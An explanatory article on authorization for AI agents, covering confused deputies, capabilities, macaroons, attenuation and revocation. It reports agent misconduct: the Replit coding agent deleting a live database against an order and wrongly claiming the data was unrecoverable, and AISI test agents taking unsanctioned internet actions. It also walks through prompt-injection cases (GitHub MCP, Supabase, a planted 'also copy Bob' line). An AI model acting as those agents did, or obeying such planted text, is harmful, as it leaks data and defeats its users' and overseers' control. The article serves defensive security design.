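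The IETF discussed agents in several sessions at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth group met jointly with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. According to Flanagan, one problem they discussed is that OAuth has never clearly separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. The `client_id` in Maria's token may identify the same report agent that all her colleagues use. If her copy starts a second agent to handle part of the task, it is unclear whose identity the second agent should present. Another session, called AUDIT, covered delegation between agents and how to trace it afterwards.

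*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February, asked for comments on a proposed project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports that it received more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a NIST post from August. The post, which draws on those responses, argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. That rules out both an agent simply impersonating its user and a service account that can't be traced to anyone.

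NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. A second post on agents, about designing identity systems for them, followed in October. The project has more guidance to publish. Until a common format exists, a company that wants both the user's and the agent's names in its logs has to check that each of its services can read and record the `act` entry.

### Three cases in which the identity was too broad

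Two security demonstrations and one accident, all from 2025, show what the overlap would have changed in practice.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a GitHub account with public and private repositories (the folders that hold a project's files). An attacker can post an issue, or bug report, on a public repository, so the researchers posted one containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions, read the private repositories and published personal details from them in the public one.

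The agent used the user's access token, so GitHub treated its requests as the user's. The user was allowed to read the private repositories and publish in the public one, so every check passed. Allowing only the permissions that both the agent and the user held would have stopped the leak only if the agent's own permissions had excluded the private repositories. An agent for reviewing public bug reports could easily have had that limit, but a general assistant for all the user's projects could not.

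*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, by the security company General Analysis, describes an attack on a PostgreSQL database hosted by Supabase. The researchers set up a customer support system and, posing as a customer, sent in a message with instructions for a coding agent. When a developer later asked the agent to show the latest support tickets, it read the message, copied secret access tokens from another table and wrote them into the ticket, where the customer could see them.

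The agent connected to the database as `service_role`, a powerful shared identity that bypasses row-level security, rather than as the developer or the customer. Limiting it to the permissions that both the developer and the agent held might not have helped, since a developer who runs the system can probably read the token table as well. That limit depends on the permissions of the person who started the agent, but the harmful instructions came from someone else. Either of two narrower identities would have worked. With access only to the support tables, the agent couldn't have read the secrets, and with read-only access, it couldn't have written them into the ticket.

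In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, reported on social media that a coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building. The agent belonged to Replit, an online programming service. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Nobody had attacked the agent. Lemkin later restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

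The agent's connection to the database carried permission to delete live data, so the database allowed the deletion. Lemkin owned the application and could have deleted the data himself, so restricting the agent to his permissions would not have prevented it. The limit had to be on the agent's own permissions, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Before the deletion, Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but he gave that order in the chat, which had no way of reaching the database.

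## Why does a permission check ignore what the user meant?

Lemkin's order to make no more changes couldn't protect the database, because a permission check doesn't take the user's wishes as an input. Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed. The best-known case involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

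Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff changed the compiler so that it also recorded which language features customers used, in a file named (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.
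3. SYSX also held Tymshare's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The customer had no permission to do this, but the compiler did, so the operating system agreed. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had the customer's permissions, meant for the customer's own files, and the licence, meant for the statistics. Hardy wrote, "The compiler had no way of expressing these intents!" Its request to open a file gave the file's name and the operation, but not which permission it was relying on.

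Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some customers might have legitimate access to that directory. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers finished it and became wrong, without being changed, when staff granted the licence.

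The licence was also much broader than the compiler needed. If it had covered only (SYSX)STAT, the billing records would have been safe. But a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. In that case, the operating system would receive two identical requests that need opposite answers:

```
check(compiler, write, (SYSX)STAT)   to record statistics         → should allow
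check(compiler, write, (SYSX)STAT)   to save a customer's output  → should deny
```

No ACL on the file can get both cases right, because the check gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same. Least privilege therefore reduces the damage a confused deputy can do without removing the confusion. Alan Karp, a specialist in capability systems, defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else", in a reply to Miller (2026) in the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*.

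Limiting the compiler to what the customer may also do would fail too, because the customer isn't allowed to write to (SYSX)STAT and the compiler could no longer record its statistics. *Stack Inspection* describes a refinement for programs in which one piece of code calls another. The check normally allows only what every caller in the chain may do, but trusted code can override this for a particular permission and so take responsibility for using it. The compiler could do that only to record its statistics.

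Tymshare's own repair was similar. It added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two sets of permissions to use. If the compiler chose the customer's permissions before opening the output file, a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. Hardy was dissatisfied because some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protection. The rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new clause that allowed something made a previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program.

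### Permissions that nobody selects

The compiler's licence was an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises but does not select. The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Linux file permissions work this way, since a program names the file it wants but not the permission it is relying on.

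Web browsers have the same weakness. After Maria logs in to a mail website, her browser keeps a cookie that proves the login and attaches it to every request to that site. If she then visits a hostile page, the page can make her browser send the mail site a request with the cookie attached. *The Confused Deputy rides again!* points out that nothing in such a request shows whether Maria or the page caused it. Websites commonly defend themselves by putting an unguessable number in their own forms. The hostile page doesn't have the number, so the site rejects its request.

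Tyler Close argued that this is a flaw in ACLs themselves. According to *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, ACLs cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because information that the decision requires is lost when one principal sends a message to another. With Hardy's case filled in, the argument has four steps:

1. The right answer to a request depends on who chose the resource. The compiler may choose to write to (SYSX)STAT, but the customer may not.
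2. When the customer asks the compiler to save its output, the message contains the file's name but no proof that the customer may write to it.
3. The compiler then makes its own request, and the ACL check uses the compiler's identity.
4. The check therefore can't distinguish a file that the customer chose from one that the compiler chose, so it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

If the customer asks the operating system directly, the problem disappears, because the principal that makes the request also chose the file.

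The third step is the most open to dispute, because a system can pass on more than the last requester's identity. The `act` entry in a token and the compound names that Abadi and colleagues proposed both record who took part, but they don't show which participant chose the file. In both requests for (SYSX)STAT, the record would list the customer and the compiler. Close's conclusion therefore holds even for ACLs that use compound names, unless something like the hat switch also indicates who chose the file.

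### Choosing a file grants access to it

Hardy's preferred solution was to replace file names with capabilities. The customer gives the compiler a capability to write to the output file, which both identifies the file and authorises its use. A customer who may not write to (SYSX)BILL has no capability for writing to it to give. The compiler separately holds a capability for (SYSX)STAT and uses it only in the code that records statistics. The compiler never has to work out whose permission applies, because each capability is supplied for a specific purpose.

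People don't normally handle capabilities, but when they choose something, a system can treat that choice as granting access to it. Laurie calls this "Designation is Authorisation". In the capability version of his file-dialog example, the dialog can create a capability for any of the user's files, but the word processor can only call the dialog. The user sees the same window as under ordinary permission checks and isn't asked any extra question about permissions.

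Laurie applies the idea to typed commands too. When a user types `cat` and a file name, the shell (the program that reads commands) could turn the name into a capability for that one file and pass it to `cat`. Maria's agent could work similarly. She would choose her reports in a dialog, and a small launcher would open them and pass the open files to the agent, which would need no permission to open files by name.

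Hardy reports that his company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. KeyKOS was one of the company's capability-based systems, so Hardy is describing his own employer's product.

Miller and colleagues, who also favour capabilities, concede that a deputy without ambient authority can still be confused. They imagine someone who carries labelled keys but tries every key at each door until one works. An agent that retries a failed call with each of its credentials does much the same.

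### When the deputy does the choosing

Capabilities solve Hardy's problem because the customer has to supply the permission along with the choice. But an attacker may still influence how a deputy uses a capability that the deputy already holds. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) examined this possibility mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, using a small programming language that they ran under either access-control or capability rules.

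They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these statements is true of every location the attacker wants to change:

- The final contents are the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written those final contents there directly.

A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails this test under access control and passes it under capabilities. But the researchers found other programs that fail even with capabilities. In one, the deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location, much as a website might pass hostile text to its database. Another writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets:

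```
if attacker_value then protected := 41 else protected := 42
```

These deputies already hold the capability they need. The attacker gives them neither a file name nor a capability, and affects only how they use their existing capability.

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every such attack if trusted code never has access to a capability to write to the locations at risk. They add that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes, since a deputy exists to do things its callers can't.

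One alternative, provenance tracking, labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write a value to a location more trusted than its label. This adds computation at runtime and requires exceptions. For instance, a customer's source code should affect the customer's bill, so a programmer has to mark that step as deliberate.

These are proofs about writing to memory in a very small language, not tests of real software. Still, a language model resembles the 41-or-42 program more than the compiler, because any text it reads may affect which call it makes next. A system that tracked every influence on Maria's agent would have to label everything the agent wrote after reading a report as influenced by that report, including the summary she asked for.

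### The planted line in Maria's report

If Maria's agent obeys the line "also copy Bob" planted in a report, it looks up Bob's address in the HR system and adds him to the message. The mail API accepts the message because Maria's token covers sending mail.

| | Hardy's compiler | Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who named the target | the customer | the author of the planted line |
| Where the name appeared | in a field for a file name | in a report to summarise |
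| Whose permission the deputy used | its own | Maria's |
| Could the person who started the task do this directly? | no | yes |
| What turned the name into a request | fixed code | a model's choice |

In both cases, somebody without permission named a target, and a program with permission acted on it. Whether Maria's agent counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only when the agent is allowed to access the resource and the user who started the task is not. Its example is an employee without access to the HR database who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. Maria is allowed to write to Bob, so her case doesn't meet that definition, but it does meet Karp's because someone else named the recipient.

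The two definitions call for different remedies. Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the user hold stops the request for salaries but not the copy to Bob. Whoever planted the line in the report has no permission to send mail as Maria, but the agent received the report as data, and neither a token nor a list of callers records who wrote the line.

An agent also differs from the compiler in how it is built. The compiler's programmers knew which code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so once the compiler could switch between permissions, they could select the right one in each place. An agent has no such separate pieces of code. Even if the mail API let it state whose instructions it was following, an agent that had mistaken the planted line for part of Maria's request would name Maria.

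Whether capabilities help depends on what the agent holds. With a capability to send any mail as Maria, it can write to Bob just as it can with her present token. If, when Maria chose Alice, the agent had received a capability to write only to Alice, it could not write to Bob even after reading his name in a report. A credential limited to one recipient would have the same effect. The planted line could still change what the agent tells Alice, just as the attacker in Rajani and colleagues' example controls the value but not the location.

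An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is trying to mislead it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. They were able to do this without escaping their sandbox because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

### Should the check consider intent?

An ordinary permission check determines only whether a token may call an operation. One response, proposed in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, is to also check whether the user's current request justifies the call. This added check can only narrow existing permissions.

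*Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a post by Auth0, which sells authorisation software, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to schedule a meeting with the design team. An attacker adds an instruction to forward all the company's customer contacts to an outside address. The agent has permission to use the calendar, contacts and email, so ordinary checks allow both actions.

Ignoring the user's intent causes a problem like the one with (SYSX)STAT. On Monday, Maria asks her agent to send the summary to Alice and Bob. On Tuesday, she names only Alice, but an instruction planted in text the agent reads adds Bob. The account, operation and recipients are the same on both days, so a permission check that uses only these must allow both messages or refuse both.

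A provenance check, which tracks where a value came from, doesn't show whether the user meant the agent to use it either. Bob's address came from the HR system, a trusted source, but Maria never asked the agent to use it. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares such values with the user's intent. On their benchmarks, it blocked trusted but unauthorised values that a provenance check accepted.

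It is hard to get a reliable account of what the user meant. If the agent states its own purpose, that statement is only as reliable as the agent.

It is hard to infer the purpose from the user's words instead, because people leave much unsaid. Auth0 notes that "Schedule a meeting" might mean only sending an invitation, or might include checking people's availability, booking a room and posting a message. People also change their minds partway through, for example by asking the agent to send the agenda too. A narrow reading of the request then blocks legitimate work, while a broad one restores the excess permissions the check was supposed to remove.

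A user might also say "the design channel" when the permission system needs that channel's exact identifier. If the software can't find the identifier, Auth0 recommends refusing the request and asking the user, because granting access to every channel would remove the restriction.

Ameur and colleagues' system had to refuse or ask the user for confirmation when it couldn't trace or identify a destination. Harmless tasks succeeded 46.7% of the time without confirmation and 93.3% with it. Even these rates relied on perfect knowledge of the user's intent, because the researchers supplied it instead of having software infer it. Most of the evidence comes from a synthetic benchmark, and the system doesn't stop an agent from sending harmful content to an approved recipient.

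The most serious objection to checking intent is that the system identifying it may be misled. *MetaPermit* uses a language model to classify each tool call as directly fulfilling the user's request, a necessary step towards it, merely supporting it, or misaligned with it. If the software can't parse the model's answer, it defaults to treating the request as high-risk and misaligned. This safeguard doesn't catch wrong answers that are correctly formatted. The model also receives the results of earlier tool calls, so a line planted in a report could reach both the model and the agent.

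### Judging intent during the task or setting limits before it

These objections apply with different force to two designs that both go by the name of intent. In one, software judges during the task whether each call fits the user's request. In the other, someone turns the request into explicit limits before the agent starts, and the check only compares values:

```
during the task:   does "send to Alice and Bob" fit what Maria asked for?
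before the task:   allowed_recipients = { alice@example.com }
                   then test: is every recipient in the set?
```

A judgement made during the task can account for things nobody foresaw, such as a missing report that Alice might be able to supply. It can also go wrong on any call, and the agent may have read planted text by then. A set of allowed recipients can't adapt this way, but a line in a report can't add Bob to it unless the agent can change the set.

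Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues for limits that no model can influence. If a model writes or expands its own limits, the protection is "circular", because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the limit. The paper examined the published code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether the values in a call, such as the account to pay, were authorised.

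Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, standing in for the output of a misled model. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a program that uses no language model, refused the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of verified accounts that an operator had written beforehand. In further tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, as well as 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test.

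Explicit limits can still contain mistakes. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because its comparison with the maximum didn't handle that case. Unlike a model's misjudgement, this kind of mistake can be traced to a specific place in the code, and Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed this one.

A merchant's payout account rarely changes, so an operator can list it once, but Maria's recipients change with every task and somebody has to supply them each time. Auth0 suggests asking a language model, before the agent acts, which tools the request needs. That is safer than asking after the agent has opened the reports, provided the model sees only Maria's own words. In Auth0's example, however, the text that the agent receives as the user's request already contains the attacker's instruction, so a model that plans from that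 text could include the export of contacts. Auth0 acknowledges that an injected prompt can claim a wider intent, and it relies on the later check to enforce the limit. But that check allows whatever the plan includes, so if the plan wrongly includes the contacts, the check will allow their export.

Maria can avoid the inference by choosing Alice from an address list in the agent's application before the task starts, much as Laurie's user picks a file. She has to do this for each new task, and add Bob herself if she later wants him to receive the summary.

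## How can a credential be narrowed before an agent receives it?

Once Maria has picked Alice from an address list, her choice has to reach the mail API in a form that the agent can't change. One way is to put the limit into the credential. Maria's application starts with a token that can send any mail as Maria, derives a weaker one that can send mail only to Alice (engineers call this attenuation), and gives the agent the weaker one.

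Wei and Xiong define attenuation for "grants", which record what an agent may do for a task. Each grant names its issuer, its holder and the task, and has a version number. Attenuation depends on its four other parts:

- C, the effects it allows, such as sending the summary to Alice
- O, obligations to meet first, such as a manager's approval
- X, rules about which sources may settle open details, such as taking Alice's address from the HR directory
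- Δ, conditions for the grant to be valid, such as an expiry time or a budget

A new grant γ′ attenuates an old grant γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if it passes four tests:

```
C′ ⊆ C     it allows nothing that the old grant did not
O ⊆ O′     it keeps every obligation
X ⊆ X′     it keeps every rule about sources
Δ′ ⇒ Δ     whenever it is valid, the old grant is valid too
```

For example, if the old grant ends at 18:00, a new grant that ends at 17:00 passes the last test, because any time before 17:00 is also before 18:00. An exact copy of the old grant passes all four tests, so attenuation guarantees only that the new grant permits no more than the old one.

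A narrower credential doesn't limit the agent if the agent can also get the original. Maria's application has to keep the broad token where the agent can't read it, which rules out a settings file in a folder the agent is allowed to open.

### Asking the issuer for less

With OAuth, the application can ask for fewer scopes when Maria gives her consent, when it uses a refresh token, or when it exchanges one token for another. Each time, the authorization server issues the new token. The agent can't remove scopes from a JWT itself, because any edit invalidates the signature. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes this as a serious obstacle for agents that hand work to other agents, because every hand-over needs a call to the server, and agents in different companies may have no server that both trust.

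Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets a program narrow a role when it starts to use it. The program sends a "session policy" with its request and receives temporary keys that work only for what both the role and the policy allow:

`session permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy`

Suppose the company keeps an archive of reports, and the analyst role can read and write all of it. Maria's application could request a session with a session policy that only allows reading the third-quarter folder, then give the agent the keys to that session. If the session policy also listed payroll files, the agent still couldn't open them, because the role doesn't include them. The one exception is that an administrator can attach a policy to the archive that names the session directly, and the session policy doesn't limit permissions granted that way.

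### Passing an open file instead of a path

When a Linux process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in a table of the process's open files. The entry records which file it is and whether the process opened it for reading or writing. A process can't create an entry by making up a number, so a descriptor works as a capability. Shells already pass descriptors to programs:

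```
summarise < /srv/reports/q3.txt
```

Here the shell opens the report and starts `summarise` with the file already open. A launcher can also send descriptors to a process that is already running. If the launcher opens a report for reading only, the agent can't write to the report through the descriptor it receives.

Passing open files to an agent limits it only if its own account can't open them by name. Through the /proc folder, a Linux process can reopen a file it holds, and the kernel then checks the account's permissions. An agent running as Maria, who may now edit the reports, could turn its read-only access into write access. Passing a descriptor for the whole folder is also risky, because a process can use it to reach the parent folder and then anything else its account may open. The launcher should therefore pass individual files to an agent whose account has few permissions, or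 also confine the agent with Landlock.

### A macaroon for one message

Descriptors work only within one computer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token for web services that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature.

A macaroon's signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and nobody can work out the key from the string. The macaroon uses each string as the key for the next HMAC computation.

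Suppose the mail API issues a macaroon for Maria's mailbox. It chooses a secret root key K and computes the first signature, t0. Maria's application then adds three caveats:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "maria-mailbox-71")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "operation = send")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "all recipients = alice@example.com")
t3 = HMAC(t2, "time < 2026-12-05 17:00")
```

The agent receives this:

```
identifier:  maria-mailbox-71
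caveats:     operation = send
             all recipients = alice@example.com
             time < 2026-12-05 17:00
signature:   t3
```

K stays with the mail API. The application keeps the original macaroon, with its signature t0, and discards t1 and t2.

The agent can add a limit because it has t3. To have a second agent send the message without attachments, it computes `t4 = HMAC(t3, "attachments = none")` and passes on the longer list with t4 in place of t3.

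The agent can't remove a limit. To drop the deadline, it would need t2, the signature from before the application added that caveat, and it can't reverse HMAC to recover t2 from t3. To drop the recipient from the middle of the list, it would need t1 to compute a new signature for the deadline, and it doesn't have t1 either. Changing "alice" to "bob" fails for the same reason.

Now suppose that at 16:20 the agent obeys the planted line and tries to send the summary to both Alice and Bob. The mail API handles the request as follows:

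1. It uses the identifier to find K.
2. It recomputes the chain from K and the listed caveats. The result equals t3, so nobody has altered the list.
3. It tests each caveat against the request. The operation is sending and the time is before 17:00, but one recipient isn't Alice.
4. It refuses the request, and neither Alice nor Bob receives the message.

The agent's other options turn out like this:

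| What the agent tries | Signature | Caveats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail Alice at 16:20 | matches | all true | allow |
| Delete the recipient caveat and mail Bob | doesn't match | not reached | deny |
| Add "all recipients = bob@example.com" and mail Bob | matches | Alice's is false | deny |
| Mail Alice at 17:05 | matches | deadline is false | deny |

If Maria decides at 16:30 that Bob should have the summary after all, the agent can't widen its macaroon, so the application has to derive a new one from the original. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that delegation needs both limits that a service can verify and rules for maintaining a credential's limits as the work changes.

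*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroons and analyses several ways to build them. The method is also fast. On Birgisson and colleagues' test server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while creating an RSA signature, a common kind of public-key signature, took 458 microseconds.

#### Conditions that another service confirms

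The mail API can check a recipient or the time by itself, but it may be unable to check whether Maria is still logged in at work. For such conditions, Birgisson and colleagues add "third-party caveats", which require proof from another service. Maria's application creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one for the company's login service and one for the mail API. The agent takes the caveat to the login service. If Maria is logged in, the service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which might be valid for only a minute. The agent's application ties the second macaroon to the first, so that nobody who receives it can reuse it elsewhere, and sends both to the mail API. The mail API and the login service don't need to communicate directly.

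### Tokens that other companies can check

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons with any caveats they like. The mail API can safely check its own macaroons, but it can't safely give another company the key to check them. Birgisson and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for speed.

Public-key signatures let a service check a signature without being able to create one. In Prakash's protocol, the user or system that starts the task signs a first block with the permitted scopes, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent that passes the work on adds a signed block with the same limits or tighter ones. Each block adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, and rejected all 600 attempted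 attacks.

Prakash also argues that macaroon caveats are too simple to express time limits or budgets. That seems too strong, since Birgisson and colleagues include time limits in their examples and let each service define its own caveats.

In a chain of signed blocks, a dishonest agent can add a block that widens the permissions it received. Suppose the first block allows mail to Alice, the dishonest agent's block allows mail to anyone, and the next agent narrows that to Bob. The last block narrows the one before it, so a service that compared only those two would accept the chain. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, therefore requires the service to check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens the scope, loosens a condition or extends the expiry. Macaroons don't need this check because each step only adds caveats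 and never restates the permissions.

Designs also differ in how a service compares one link with the next. Prakash's longer tokens contain rules that the service must evaluate with a small logic engine. *InterSAGE* (2026) instead starts with a signed set of permissions, so each later narrowing needs only a signature check and an intersection of sets.

Madden (2024) describes OAuth access tokens built as macaroons, with ordinary OAuth fields such as scope, audience and expiry as caveats. When an API checks such a token with the authorization server, the server applies the caveats and returns the earliest expiry time among them, so the API doesn't have to process macaroons itself. Madden's main argument against using macaroons is that they have no standard.

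### A proof that delegation can't add permissions

Wei and Xiong prove a limit on chains of any length, provided that every hand-over is an attenuation and a checkpoint verifies its credential and applies the permission test. Every grant γ in the chain then satisfies γ ≤ γ₀, where γ₀ is the first grant, and no sequence of calls can get permission for an effect outside C₀, the set of effects that γ₀ allows.

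The proof is by induction:

1. The first grant satisfies γ₀ ≤ γ₀, since every set is a subset of itself.
2. Suppose some grant γₙ satisfies γₙ ≤ γ₀, and its holder issues γₙ₊₁ ≤ γₙ. Then Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ ⊆ C₀. The new grant also keeps every condition in γₙ, which kept every condition in γ₀. So γₙ₊₁ ≤ γ₀.
3. The checkpoint tests each call against the grant presented with it. By the first two steps, that grant allows only effects in C₀.

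The mathematics of narrowing a credential is simple, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Grants must be impossible to forge, and every action the agent takes must pass through a checkpoint that refuses anything it doesn't recognise. The credential must also contain the actual limits, because a scope name like `mail.send` doesn't specify the recipient.

Even then, the theorem covers only what the checkpoints permit. If the mail service secretly forwards a copy of each message, it does so without permission. To rule this out, Wei and Xiong must also assume that each service's declared effects include everything it does. The theorem also covers only grants derived from γ₀, so a second agent with its own service account can still use that account's permissions.

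#### Tests on chains of agents

Wei and Xiong cite cA2A as evidence that such chains are practical. It extends Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in 2025 for agents to pass tasks to one another. According to Wei and Xiong, the cA2A technical report, by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, describes attenuation checks over 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system also rejected credentials that someone replayed within a chain or spliced in from another. Checking took about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over, so five hand-overs would take about 1.1 milliseconds.

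Siddique is Chief Platform Officer at OPAQUE, according to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, so at least one of the report's writers works for a company with a product in this area. Generated chains are a good test of whether the code applies the attenuation rule, but they can't show whether the first grant in a real task was narrow enough.

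*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a prototype against 15 attacks on a chain with four parties, and the prototype rejected 14. The experiment used a fixed number of hand-overs and didn't cover simultaneous replays or a system restart. Handling either case depends on a reliable record of which credentials have already been used.

### Limits that don't survive the trip

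A limit in a credential works only if the service can check it. A service accepts a macaroon only if every caveat is true, so it rejects one that contains a caveat it doesn't recognise. This is safe, but the agent can't do its work. Gmail's scopes can't limit an agent to emailing only Alice. For a service like that, a program between the agent and the service has to hold the broad token, check the recipients and forward only the requests it approves.

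Suppose a mail tool server accepts the macaroon and then calls Gmail with a token for `gmail.send`. The limit to sending survives, but the recipient and the deadline disappear. Wei and Xiong describe this with sets. If R is the set of effects that the original limits permit and τ(R) is the set permitted after translation, then:

`R ⊆ τ(R), with equality only if the translation loses no effective limit`

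An action must pass both checks, so the tool server can still block a message to Bob. If it fails to, Gmail will accept the message. Wei and Xiong propose that each message between systems include a security label, a fingerprint of the limits, a version number for the grant and a sequence number. The next system could then detect a missing limit. Neither MCP nor A2A has these fields built in.

#### Two agents, two purchases

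Suppose Maria's agent is allowed to book one flight, and it asks two other agents to look for a good fare, giving each a copy of this permission. Both copies are valid attenuations, but the two agents can book two flights between them. The theorem doesn't prevent this because it only compares sets of permitted effects, regardless of how often anyone uses them.

The agents need a shared record. Looking up the number of bookings before buying isn't enough, since both agents could look before either buys. Wei and Xiong require the record to check the budget and reserve part of it in a single step, so that this always holds:

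`reserved + completed ≤ budget`

With a budget of one, the first agent's reservation succeeds and the second agent's fails. Each booking also has its own identifier, so an agent that retries after a lost connection doesn't buy twice. If nobody knows whether a purchase went through, the record counts it as completed until someone finds out.

Budgets for individual tasks can still add up to too much. Ten tasks with $5 each can spend $50, so Wei and Xiong add a budget for each user across all tasks. With these records, agents can still narrow a credential offline, but they must reach the record to spend from a shared budget.

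### Ending access early

If Maria cancels the task at 16:30, the agent's macaroon remains valid until 17:00 unless the mail API learns of the change. The API could delete the root key, which would cancel the original macaroon and everything derived from it, including copies that other agents still need. Engineers usually choose among more selective methods, which solve different problems:

| Method | How long a cancelled credential still works | What it needs |
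|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | until it expires | frequent renewals from an issuer that is online |
| Revocation list | until the resource receives the update and applies it | an up-to-date list at every resource |
| Binding to a key | until it expires | a private key for each agent |

A short lifetime is the simplest way to narrow a credential, and it works even when the resource can't contact the issuer. But if tokens last one minute, an agent that works for two hours needs about 120 of them, and it has to stop if the issuer goes down.

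A revocation list lets tokens last longer. If the mail API downloads the list every five minutes, a cancelled token may keep working for up to five minutes. If the download fails, the API must either refuse all requests or accept tokens that Maria may have cancelled. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) says that a gateway between agents and tools hasn't finished revoking access when it receives a revocation notice. A request that the gateway approved just before the notice may still be running. Wei and Xiong add that revocation can stop new operations and help cancel unfinished ones, but it can't recall a message that the agent has already sent.

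A token can be bound to a key so that someone who steals the token can't use it without the key. The token names a public key, and the agent's application has to prove that it holds the matching private key. The two usual methods are DPoP, in which the application signs a small proof for each request, and mutual TLS, in which it proves possession of the key when the connection opens. *A2ABreak* (2026) recommends binding tokens to keys in A2A, where an agent in the middle of a chain can keep the credentials it forwards and reuse them later. The paper also recommends limiting each credential to one audience.

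A key doesn't help when the agent itself is misled, because the agent's application will still prove that it holds the key when it sends a harmful request. A key also can't stop an agent from deliberately acting for someone else. Laurie notes that whoever holds a capability can use it on another party's behalf as long as the two can communicate.

Macaroons let Maria's company combine these methods. The application can add one caveat that requires a signature from the agent's key, and another that requires a proof from the login service that expires after one minute. The main macaroon can then last all afternoon. If Maria cancels the task, the login service stops issuing proofs and the agent loses access within a minute. The mail API doesn't have to keep a revocation list.

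## How can the least privilege for a task be worked out?

None of these ways of narrowing a credential determines what the narrower credential should permit. Least privilege assumes that someone can list a job's needs before it starts, but Maria's agent discovers what it needs as it works. It can't ask for permission to write to Alice's address until it has found it, and if a report is missing, it may have to search another folder or ask a colleague for the file.

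*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that an agent hold only the permissions it needs for its current task, and that these change as the task does. To determine these permissions, an administrator can write rules beforehand, software can derive them from the agent's plan or the user's request, or the user can grant each one when the agent asks for it.

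### Rules that an administrator sets in advance

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that fulfils the user's request. They concede that nobody may know this set in advance, so their system, SEAgent, doesn't try to compute it. An administrator labels every tool once, and a few general rules block dangerous sequences of tools in every task. The labels for a tool are:

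| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | local, external, physical |
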